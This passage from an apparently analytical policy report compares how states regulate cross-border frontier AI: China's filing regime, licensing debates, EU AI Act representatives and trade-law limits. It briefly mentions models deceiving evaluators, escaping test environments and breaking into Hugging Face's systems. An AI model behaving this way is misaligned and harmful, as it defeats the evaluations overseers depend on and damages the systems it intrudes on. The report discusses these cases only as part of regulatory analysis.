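The procedure need not take long, even without a legal deadline. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that Beijing officials cut the average to two months by advising applicants individually. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China, so its officials have had more practice than most.

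Regulators still police AI products despite the approval requirement. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of services that have filed or registered, though many of these products may have broken rules unrelated to filing or registration.

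China's experience shows that a state can run a large-scale approval system for AI. It is weaker evidence on whether officials can judge the gravest risks of frontier models, because the tests mostly concern a model's outputs. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that TC260's latest safety framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, but is only guidance. Regulators can examine how a provider trained its model, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow the training as it happens. Zhao also pointed out that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company might therefore need approval for a chatbot but not for releasing the model behind it.

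### Foreign models in China

The Interim Measures also cover services offered in China from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the national regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Providers file through the regulator's local office, so a foreign provider without a company in China has no obvious place to apply.

Apple's experience shows what a foreign company may have to do instead. It released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in autumn 2024. United Daily News' *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了* (2026) reported that Apple completed a filing for China on 8 July 2026 through a subsidiary in Shanghai. The approval covered iPhones. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026) reported that Shanghai's regulator announced a further registration in November, for tablets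 and laptops. By then Apple had trained a model specifically for China with support from Alibaba, whose Qwen model supplies some of the features. Apple was also due to use Baidu's AI, according to an unnamed source in The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator*.

Apple planned to offer its AI features to the Chinese public in December 2026, more than two years after the American launch. CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* cites an analyst who blames the delay on "compliance costs" rather than slow research. It also mentions requirements to use local data centres and process data in China. Samsung also completed a filing in July, so foreign companies are not excluded, but Apple cleared the process with a Chinese subsidiary, Chinese partners and a different model.

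The makers of the leading American models have not taken this route. CNA considers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic unlikely to get clearance, but the companies themselves also ban or restrict Chinese users. It is therefore unclear how many foreign models the filing system alone would keep out.

### Approval in other countries

Few other governments require approval before a provider may release a general-purpose model. The EU does not. The United States reviews some frontier models before release, but as their home state.

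The United Kingdom does not require approval before launch. In 2024 its government was preparing a frontier AI bill, which Caputo, Belfield and colleagues discussed with a group of experts (*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, 2024). The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with the companies, but it cannot forbid a launch. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Merits & Tree lists as taking effect in January 2026, requires developers of models with very high training compute to assess and reduce risks and report the results, but they do not have to wait for approval.

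Vietnam comes closer to requiring authorisation before a service may start. Under its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, high-risk AI systems must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against official requirements, before use. For some of these systems, an outside body must issue a certificate. Whether a certificate is required depends on what the system does, so a model does not need one merely because it is powerful.

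Product law can have a similar effect elsewhere. In the EU, a symptom-triage tool like the programmer's would normally count as a medical device. It would need a certificate from an independent body before clinics could use it, even though the model behind it would not need one.

### The case for licensing frontier models

The best-known case for going further is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). It proposed that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers.

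Frontier models might need special regulation for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. A developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is deployed. And a model's capabilities can spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation. A licence lets a regulator check the developer's precautions before the service starts, whereas fines come after the harm. Governments already use licences for this reason in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and banking.

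A developer would get a deployment licence only if it met safety standards, and would keep the licence only while it continued to meet them. The standards could include tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts and rules that tie release to the results. A model with no severe risks could be released without special restrictions. If a model could help design both vaccines and more dangerous viruses, its developer might have to verify customers' identities and monitor use closely. If no safeguard could reduce a severe risk enough, the developer should not deploy the model.

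The argument for a development licence is that a model can do harm before its release, if someone steals it or the company uses it internally on a large scale. The licence could require strong security and a risk assessment before each large training run. The paper compares the licence to American rules under which experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins.

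Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing would be justified only if there was evidence that models could cause large-scale harm and if other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. Since then, models have become far more capable, and OpenAI's have broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the first condition looks closer to being met. The second depends partly on whether governments can make lighter duties, such as the EU's notification rule, work.

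### Objections to licensing

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. Large developers can afford lawyers and safety teams, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting for approval. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who gave feedback on the 2023 paper, published a rebuttal within days of its release. He argued that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would give those companies a dangerous concentration of power.

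A high threshold is one answer, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for an application. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for smaller developers. To stop companies from gaining too much influence over the regulator, they suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. The Services Directive is stricter and bans an applicant's competitors from taking part in individual decisions. This ban would be hard to follow for frontier AI, because many of the people who best understand the models work for competing developers. None of these measures fully resolves Howard's concern that even a well-run scheme would give a few companies control of the most powerful models.

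Delay is the next problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring approval for American models and think courts would probably accept a carefully written scheme. But they expect Congress would have to pass a new law first, and they warn that American agencies' normal procedures may be too slow for AI. If a review takes six months, the regulator may approve a model just as its developer is ready to replace it.

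Regulators can save time by starting their review before the model is finished. Mark and Scher point to American drug regulation, where officials are involved from early trials, and to nuclear power, where a company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. A government could also license the company instead of each model, as it does with banks, so that a trusted developer could release new versions without applying again. That would be much faster, but officials would approve the company's way of working without examining its latest model.

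Many governments also lack the staff to judge an application. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found most weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy risky models. An authority without expertise might refuse everything it does not understand, but it would more probably approve whatever the company's own report supported, and the public would take the licence as proof of an independent check.

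Higher pay and outside testers can help a large state build this expertise. A smaller host state could rely partly on other states. For the British bill, Caputo and colleagues recommended accepting credible assurances from foreign regulators while keeping the power to act directly to prevent harm in an emergency. So a lack of expertise is a strong argument against every host state running its own full review, but a weaker one against licensing by a few well-staffed authorities.

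The criteria will also go out of date, as the EU's compute threshold is already doing. A test written for chatbots may miss what an AI agent can do with a web browser and a bank account. If models can recognise and deceive their evaluators, a good test result is weaker evidence that they are safe. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that technical experts update the standards regularly, and suggested that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment of deployed models, perhaps every three months.

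Frequent updates also make the tests harder for companies to predict. The Services Directive requires clear criteria that companies know in advance, because otherwise officials can favour some applicants over others. If the regulator changes its tests every few months, a company may train a model for half a year and then face a test that did not exist when it began. But if the regulator publishes the exact questions early, developers can train their models to pass them. Driving examiners publish what a candidate must be able to do but not the route. An AI regulator could similarly publish its requirements but not the exact questions, as long as it had the staff to keep writing new tests.

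## Local representatives and single contact points

EU law has three arrangements to help foreign providers and officials reach the right contact, and their names are confusingly similar. Under the Services Directive, a "point of single contact" is a website where a company can complete its paperwork, such as a notification or licence application. Under the EU AI Act, a "single point of contact" is a national office through which authorities can find their counterparts in other countries when they need help. Lawyers often also use "point of contact" for the authorised representative, whom officials with questions about the service can contact instead of the provider.

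### Portals for foreign companies

A Danish company that wants to open a hotel in Portugal may need approvals from the municipality, the fire service and the tourism authority, and its staff may not read Portuguese. Article 6 of the Services Directive requires Portugal to let the company submit every declaration, notification and application through a point of single contact. The contact point only passes these on, and the fire service still decides whether the building is safe.

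Under Article 7, the portal must also explain which rules apply, which authorities are responsible, how to search public registers and how to challenge a decision. Its staff do not have to give legal advice on individual cases. Article 8 requires that the company be able to do all this electronically from Denmark, except where officials have to inspect a building or test somebody's abilities in person.

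Member states had to have these portals ready by the end of 2009. Just over a year later, EUROCHAMBRES's *Services Directive* (2011), a survey by the association of European chambers of commerce, found that the portals worked fully in only 14 countries. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2011) reported that relatively few companies used them and most companies were still unaware of the opportunities the directive had created.

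The EU then opened the Single Digital Gateway, an entry point to the national websites, in 2020 as part of the Your Europe portal. According to the European Commission (2023), member states had to put procedures in 21 areas fully online by the end of 2023, including for users from other member states. They also had to connect to a system for exchanging documents, so that a Portuguese authority, for example, could obtain a certificate directly from the Danish authority that holds it.

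In a 2023 survey cited in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)534* (2023), 90.3% of businesses rated the gateway's portal satisfactory or better. But the survey reached only people who had already found the portal, and it did not measure how many foreign companies used it.

The best evidence on foreign companies comes from the European Court of Auditors' *Single market for services* (2026). In June 2025 the auditors sent questions to 8,175 points of single contact. Italy had 7,886 of them because it gives the job to municipalities and chambers of commerce, and only 1.3% of the Italian contact points replied. The results are more reliable for the 16 member states with one central portal, all of which answered.

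Only the French, Polish and Swedish portals met all the directive's requirements. In eight of the 16 states, companies could not complete all the necessary formalities through the portal. Nine portals lacked some of the required information. Across the whole Union, 13 member states did not let foreign companies use their own national electronic identification on every portal, and the portals of six could not be reached through the Single Digital Gateway.

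More than half of the central portals received fewer than 50 requests a year for information or help from companies in other member states. This figure leaves out companies that filed their forms without asking anything. Many portals were incomplete, so it is more likely that companies went elsewhere for help than that the websites were clear enough to prompt few questions. The auditors cite a 2024 survey in which businesses facing barriers abroad usually took legal advice or contacted a chamber of commerce.

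The provider in A needs such a portal less inside the EU, because it sends its notices through EU SEND and only the AI Office supervises its model. A portal that also covered California, New York and South Korea would save it more effort, but none exists, and those governments would first have to agree on what information they wanted.

### National contact offices under the AI Act

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most products that companies build with general-purpose models. A member state can divide this work among several authorities. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had chosen about 15, including its central bank and data protection authority. Finland's include its energy and medicines agencies. Each state must choose one of its authorities as the single point of contact, and the Commission publishes a list of these contact points.

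The single contact point mainly relays information. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, the German office collects the names, responsibilities and email addresses of the country's AI authorities and passes them to the Commission. It also handles messages from the AI Office and other member states, and submits reports that the responsible authorities have not submitted themselves.

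This matters when a problem crosses borders. Suppose the triage tool tells patients with chest pain to stay at home. Health officials in B want to know whether clinics in other member states have noticed the same fault, and the contact offices can tell them whom to ask. They may also need information about the model behind the tool. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot otherwise get such information, Article 75 of the Act lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. But the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. As 高 reports, the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

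Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and single contact points. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an academic study, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. By September 2025 seven had a single contact point, according to CADE's *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland*. In March 2026 there were eight on the Commission's list, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

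Not all of these eight were final. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked the offices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting formal adoption. The list was also incomplete. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had clearly designated their authorities, including Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which were not on the Commission's list that spring.

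In the latest count, from November 2026, the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026) that 16 of the 27 member states had still not met the deadline for choosing supervisory authorities. Ten had made only provisional decisions, and the other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had chosen no authority. The count doesn't cover contact offices, but a contact office must be one of these authorities, so probably no more than 11 states had made a final choice of contact office.

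The sources disagree about Hungary and Denmark. Hungary appears among the states with no authority in November, but the Future of Life Institute found a government decree appointing one. The institute also cites a Danish law that named a supervisor from August 2025, while B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had none and that Danes therefore had no national route for complaints. A government might name an authority in law without completing the other steps the EU expects.

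The gaps show little sign of closing quickly. A record of negotiations from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that Ireland supported further discussion of a German idea to extend the deadline, or to pause before the Commission acts against late states. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, found that officials considered the contact offices key to cooperation but expected no quick solution. In November Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to begin formal proceedings against the late states.

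The missing offices are a bigger problem for the triage tool than for the frontier model behind it, because people can complain about the model directly to the AI Office. 高 reports that the Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on a model and believe its provider has broken the rules.

### The representative under Article 54

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers established outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they place a general-purpose model on the market. For the provider in A, this means before it opens the API to users in B. The provider must appoint the representative by written mandate, and the AI Office can ask the representative for a copy in an official EU language.

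The mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties, including the safety duties for a systemic-risk model
- keep the provider's contact details and a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, if the Office makes a reasoned request
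- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model, including when it is part of another company's product.

Officials can address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on any compliance issue. The health officials in B could therefore write to the model provider's representative about the triage tool, even though the programmer in C made it.

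The representative of a provider that released its model on 1 August 2026 would have to keep the documentation for ten years, until August 2036, probably long after the model had gone out of use. But since the Commission treats later improvements as part of the same model, the period may not restart with each update. If it doesn't, the representative would have to keep the documents for a version from 2034 for only about two years.

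If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The provider is therefore paying a firm that may have to report it, and the AI Office loses its local contact just when something has gone wrong. Article 54 does not say who keeps the documents after that or how soon the provider must find a replacement.

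Providers do not need a representative for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations still needs a representative in the Union.

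The exemption spares universities and small developers a cost, but it leaves officials with no representative to contact about a capable open model below the threshold. If the Commission later designates such a model as posing systemic risk, the exemption ends and the provider has to appoint a representative. The article requires that appointment before the model reaches the market, but by then the model is already on thousands of computers.

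### Liability under EU law

A provider that appoints no representative risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission can restrict its model. Friedl, in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, writes that authorities can also fine representatives, but the clause Friedl cites covers only representatives of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The Act's separate article on fines for general-purpose models mentions only providers. The AI Office therefore has no obvious way to fine a frontier provider's representative who ignores a breach, though it can act against the provider.

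The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has had a similar rule since 2018. Under Article 27, a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the Union, or monitors their behaviour there, must appoint a representative in a member state where some of those people are. The company is exempt if it handles personal data only occasionally, does not handle sensitive data on a large scale and is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Both officials and individuals can write to the representative, so a patient could ask it what a company has done with her medical data.

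In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that representatives under the GDPR were directly liable only for their own duties, such as keeping records and answering officials. The regulation's preamble seems to go further, saying that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the law. The High Court in London agreed with the Board in 2021, in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*. A man had sued the British representative of an American company because he objected to the profile of him in the company's database. The judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that lawmakers would have said so clearly if they had meant representatives to answer for the companies that appoint them.

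Regulators can fine companies for not having a representative. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers. The site would also have to pay €20,000 for every two weeks it continued without a representative, up to €120,000. But a company that ignores the duty to appoint a representative may also ignore the fine.

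Under Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, authorities can hold a platform's representative liable when the platform breaks the law, and can still act against the platform itself. The platform must also give its representative enough powers and resources to cooperate promptly.

The law gives platforms an incentive to appoint a representative. A platform that does so deals mainly with the regulator in the representative's country, while one that does not can face regulators in all 27 member states. Telegram, which has its headquarters in Dubai, appointed a firm in Brussels, so the Belgian telecoms regulator supervises it. The AI Act cannot offer frontier providers this incentive, because the AI Office is the only supervisor of their models whether or not they appoint a representative.

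### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a representative only from large foreign companies. The government's decree sets three thresholds, and a company without an office in the country must appoint a representative if it passes any one of them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in that year
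- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of that year.

OpenAI and Google are well above these thresholds. The programmer in C would fall below all of them even if a few Korean clinics bought the triage tool.

The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures, asks the government whether a system counts as "high-impact" and helps to keep safety documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing so, the law treats the breach as the company's own. This is the reverse of the EU's rule for platforms, and it stops a company from blaming a careless representative. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is a small sum for a large developer.

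Vietnam's AI law requires a foreign provider of a high-risk AI system to have a contact point in the country. If the system also needs a certificate before use, the provider must have either a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A model's power alone does not trigger these requirements or the need for a certificate.

| Law | Foreign companies that must appoint a representative | Who is liable |
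|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | The provider; no separate fine for the representative |
| GDPR, Article 27 | Companies that serve or monitor people in the Union, with exceptions | The company; the representative only for its own duties |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Online intermediaries that serve the Union | The company, and potentially the representative for the company's breaches |
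| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies above any of three size thresholds | The company, including for the representative's breaches |

### A representative without money or expertise

Suppose the provider in A appoints a one-person agency that represents 40 other foreign companies, has €200,000 in the bank and has never tested an AI model. Officials could reach the provider just as easily by email. For simple questions, a contact need not be local. The European Court of Auditors notes that most member states do not require companies that send workers abroad to have a contact person in the country where the workers are.

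But the agency, unlike an email address, gives the AI Office a reliable way to deliver formal decisions. Delivering one to a company in a foreign country may require going through that country's authorities, which can take months. Because the provider has agreed in writing that officials can address the agency instead, it cannot easily claim that it never received the decision. When the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, a mandate of this kind gave it someone within the Union to write to.

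The stored documents are also useful, particularly if the provider goes bankrupt or stops replying. However, the agency has only what the provider sent and may not notice if a page is missing. The documents describe the model but do not include its weights, so officials cannot use them to run their own tests.

The agency's duty to check the provider's compliance is much less useful. Friedl points out that checking a general-purpose model can require access to a wide range of internal documents. Even with that access, the agency could confirm that a report on dangerous capabilities exists but not whether the tests were any good. The agency also has a financial reason not to check too closely, because it loses a client if it finds a breach and reports it.

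Making the agency liable, as the Digital Services Act does for platforms, would help only a little. If p is the yearly probability of a fine, F the size of the fine and A the agency's assets, the agency's expected loss is

p × min(F, A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider has a turnover of €10 billion, so that the maximum fine is €300 million, and that the chance of this fine is 2% a year. A representative that could pay the whole fine would expect to lose €6 million a year, and would want to examine the provider carefully before taking the job. The agency can lose no more than its €200,000, so its expected loss is only €4,000 a year, which it might simply add to its fee. Economists call a party that can't pay the full amount it is liable for "judgment-proof".

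A state can deal with this by requiring the representative to carry insurance, or the provider to leave a deposit. An insurer that might have to pay €300 million would have its own reasons to ask about the provider's safety tests. Or the state can insist on a more substantial representative, as South Korea did in its data protection law in 2025. From then on, foreign companies that already had a Korean subsidiary had to appoint it instead of an outside agent.

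The largest American developers could easily meet such a rule in the EU, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have companies in Ireland. Officials can question a subsidiary's staff and a court can seize its money, though the staff may work in sales and know little more about the model's training than an agency does. Smaller providers with no European subsidiary are the most likely to rely on an agency. A host state that required them to open a subsidiary might breach trade agreements that forbid it to make local presence a condition of supplying services across the border.

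## What trade law and EU law let a host state require

Suppose B wants to require every company that offers a frontier model there to appoint a representative in B and to submit each new model to a public laboratory for evaluation before launch. B may have given up part of its freedom to impose these duties. In trade agreements, governments promise not to put certain obstacles in the way of foreign services, and the EU's member states have promised one another much more.

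The provider in A cannot sue B under a trade agreement such as the GATS. It has to persuade A's government to bring a case, which A may not want to do if it is negotiating with B about something else.

### Commitments under the GATS

Under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995), a member must treat services from every other member at least as well as it treats like services from any other country. So B could not normally require Chinese companies to appoint representatives while exempting American ones. Most of the agreement's stricter rules apply only in sectors where B has made commitments.

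Many of those commitments date from the 1990s and do not mention AI. The closest entry in the usual list of sectors is "computer and related services", which includes data processing and was opened widely by many members. Old commitments can cover new technology. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled that China's promise to admit foreign distributors of sound recordings extended to selling music online. A would therefore have a good argument that the API is a form of data processing. Its argument would be weaker for the triage tool, because B could call the tool a health service, and many governments promised little in that sector.

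Where B has made a commitment, the market access rule in Article XVI forbids it to cap the number of suppliers or the volume of service, or to require a particular type of legal entity, unless it reserved the right to. The leading case is Antigua and Barbuda's complaint against American laws that prohibited online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero, and so as a breach of the market access rule. Critics replied that the laws set no quota and only regulated how companies could offer gambling, a reading that would have left the United States much more freedom.

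Under the Appellate Body's reasoning, B would have difficulty defending a rule that banned access to models over the internet and allowed only those running on servers in B. The evaluation is different because any number of models can pass it. But if the laboratory had no staff and never finished an evaluation, A could argue that B had in effect set a quota of zero.

Article XVII, on national treatment, requires B to treat foreign services no less favourably than its own. B can treat them differently, as long as it does not put them at a competitive disadvantage. Only foreign providers would need a representative, but B's own companies already have an address where officials can reach them, and an agency's fee for acting as representative is small compared with the cost of running a frontier model. The EU has required representatives under its data protection law since 2018, and no government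 has challenged the requirement in a WTO dispute.

The evaluation would formally apply to everyone, but most host states have no frontier developer, so only foreign companies would have to wait for the laboratory while smaller local models went straight to market. A could say that this distorts competition. B would answer that a model that can design a virus is not "like" one that cannot, and that B would test an equally capable local model too.

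Licensing rules that are neither quotas nor discriminatory still come under Article VI, on domestic regulation. In sectors where B has made commitments, it must administer these rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and decide on a complete application within a reasonable time. A can also complain if a licensing rule undermines B's commitment, but A must show both that the rule is opaque, needlessly burdensome or in itself a restriction on supply, and that A could not reasonably have expected it when B made the commitment. In 1995 nobody expected tests for frontier models, so B would have to defend the tests as clear and no stricter than necessary.

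### Exceptions for safety and security

If B loses on any of these points, it can invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV. They allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or life and health, or to enforce laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety. The public order exception applies only if there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Whether a measure is necessary depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether B could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure.

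No panel would call the aim of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons trivial. A's best argument would be that B could rely on tests already done elsewhere, so B would have to explain what testing in its own laboratory would add.

A necessary measure can still fail if B applies it in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals, but it lost because another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. B would run the same risk if it exempted a national champion from the laboratory's tests.

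The agreement's security exception lets B take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to supplying a military establishment, to nuclear materials, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on the matching exception for trade in goods, decided that a government cannot establish such an emergency just by declaring one. An ordinary peacetime launch would be hard to fit into any of these categories, even if B's military were very worried about it. The security exceptions in CPTPP and USMCA, two regional agreements discussed below, have no such list and give governments much more room to act.

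WTO rulings have also become harder to enforce. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because it has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals between themselves. McLoone (2026), in *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, counts 62 participants with over 60% of world trade. The United States, home of most leading frontier developers, is not one of them. WTO rules now influence governments mainly when they draft laws, because ministries still check new laws against their trade commitments.

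### The Reference Paper on licensing procedures

The GATS says little about how officials should handle an application. A group of members filled part of this gap with a Reference Paper, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on the Conclusion of Negotiations on Services Domestic Regulation* (2021). If B is a participant and requires a licence for a frontier model, it should:

- avoid making the provider approach more than one authority for each application, where practicable
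- give an indicative timeframe, again where practicable
- tell the provider how its application is progressing, if it asks
- decide within a reasonable time once the application is complete
- give reasons for a refusal, as far as possible, and not bar the provider from applying again merely because it failed before.

B must also use objective and transparent criteria, charge reasonable fees and make decisions independently of any company that supplies the service. It could not let staff seconded from a rival developer decide whether the provider's model passes. B should publish draft rules and let companies and other governments comment, but only where this is practicable and fits its legal system.

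The paper is much less strict than the EU's Services Directive. Its timeframe is only indicative, and B can announce in advance that silence means refusal. If several authorities share responsibility for a service, B can still require several applications. In the presentation *The WTO Disciplines on Services Domestic Regulation*, WTO legal officer Bertola (2025) acknowledges "significant built in flexibilities" and notes that the rules apply only to sectors with commitments. According to a WTO factsheet (2024), the rules also barely affect the content of regulation. B can set the pass mark of its safety test as high as it likes, provided that the provider can find out what the mark is.

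According to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026), 72 economies have committed to the rules, which are now in force for 58 WTO members. Participants, which include the United States, the EU and China, must extend the benefits to companies from every WTO member, so the provider can rely on B's promises even if A has made none. China's Interim Measures for generative AI set no timeframe for decisions on filings, which appears inconsistent with the rules, though their words "to the extent practicable" would give China a defence.

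### Clauses against compulsory local presence

Some regional agreements go further and forbid B to require a local office. One is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Article 10.6, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, lets suppliers from the other parties sell services across the border without being resident in the country or keeping "a representative office or any form of enterprise" there.

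A rule that forced the provider to open a subsidiary in B would plainly breach this article. A duty to appoint a representative is probably lawful if the provider can hire an independent agency. The article concerns what the supplier itself must establish or maintain. The office belongs to the agency, and a contract with an agency is neither an enterprise nor a residence. The same reasoning answers the objection A could raise that an agency that takes official letters and stores documents is in effect a representative office.

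The distinction affects how governments can solve the problem of representatives with no money. Vietnam's AI law lets some foreign providers choose between a commercial presence and a representative, and that choice makes the law easier to defend under CPTPP. South Korea is not a party to CPTPP, but its trade agreement with the United States has a similar clause. Requiring companies to appoint an existing subsidiary, as Korea's data protection law does, is safer than requiring them to create one.

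B could also require a deposit or insurance. CPTPP's services chapter applies to requirements for bonds and other financial security but does not ban them, so B would mainly have to require the same of its own companies in similar circumstances.

Article 10.7 lets parties keep existing rules that they have listed and reserve whole sectors for future restrictions. The agreement's general and security exceptions also apply. A government that reserved health services, for example, might be free to require the maker of the triage tool, but not the company behind the model, to have a local office. The clause protects only suppliers from countries that are party to the agreement. The United States withdrew before the agreement took effect, so it does not protect an American developer that serves Japan directly from California.

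The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) contains a similar clause on offices. It also bars the parties from making a company use or locate computers in their territory as a condition for doing business there. Canada therefore could not require an American provider to run its model in a Canadian data centre so that inspectors could visit.

### Source code and model weights

Companies worry that a government that examines their software will leak it to competitors, so trade negotiators have added clauses on source code, the instructions programmers write. Article 14.17 of CPTPP, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, forbids member countries to require access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

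Article 19.16 of USMCA, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), drops both limits and also covers algorithms "expressed in that source code". The definition of an algorithm is broad and covers any defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. But an explicit exception lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

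Whether B's evaluation is allowed depends on what its laboratory wants to see.

| What the laboratory asks for | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to test questions through the API | Allowed | Allowed |
| The provider's own test results | Allowed | Allowed |
| A detailed account of the training method | Probably allowed | Open to challenge if it reveals an algorithm in the code |
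| The model's weights | Not expressly covered | Not expressly covered |
| Source code from every provider before launch | Forbidden for mass-market software | Forbidden |
| Source code in a specific investigation | Arguably allowed, since it is not a condition of sale | Allowed, with safeguards |

These clauses matter less for most current evaluations than either side in the debate suggests, because a laboratory can learn a great deal about a model by questioning it, without reading its code. They would matter more if they came to cover the weights. Testers sometimes need the weights, or something close to them, to find out whether further training could remove a model's safeguards.

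Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* reports that the industry group CCIA wants to bar governments from requesting information on model weights as a condition for market access. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked the US Trade Representative to reject such proposals and to remove the existing protection for source code. They argue in their letter (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026) that secrecy rules stop governments from screening AI before it does harm. ITIF, a Washington think tank, defends the source code protection in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) as a safeguard against forced disclosure of intellectual property.

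Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, published a more legal objection, that Article 19.16 has no general exception for routine oversight. This is right about code that every company must hand over before it can sell, but less convincing about the whole article, because "inspection" and "examination" cover more than enforcement cases. B could argue that a test of one named model is a specific examination. A would reply that if every model must be examined, the exception leaves nothing of the rule. Nobody knows which reading would win. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by an association of trade compliance professionals, listed no completed panel report on the digital chapter as of October.

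The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so if the hospital belongs to the state, its managers can refuse to buy the model unless the provider lets an auditor read the code. A large public health service might get more from a provider this way than its regulator could.

The clause's future is also uncertain. The United States declined to renew USMCA in its existing form on 1 July 2026, which led to annual reviews. The digital chapter remains binding for now, but the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) notes that the agreement will end on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries confirm they want to continue it.

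### Online services inside the EU

EU member states have much less freedom to impose requirements on services from other member states. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers "information society services", meaning services normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. A chatbot or model API fits this description, even if the user pays nothing and the company earns its money in other ways.

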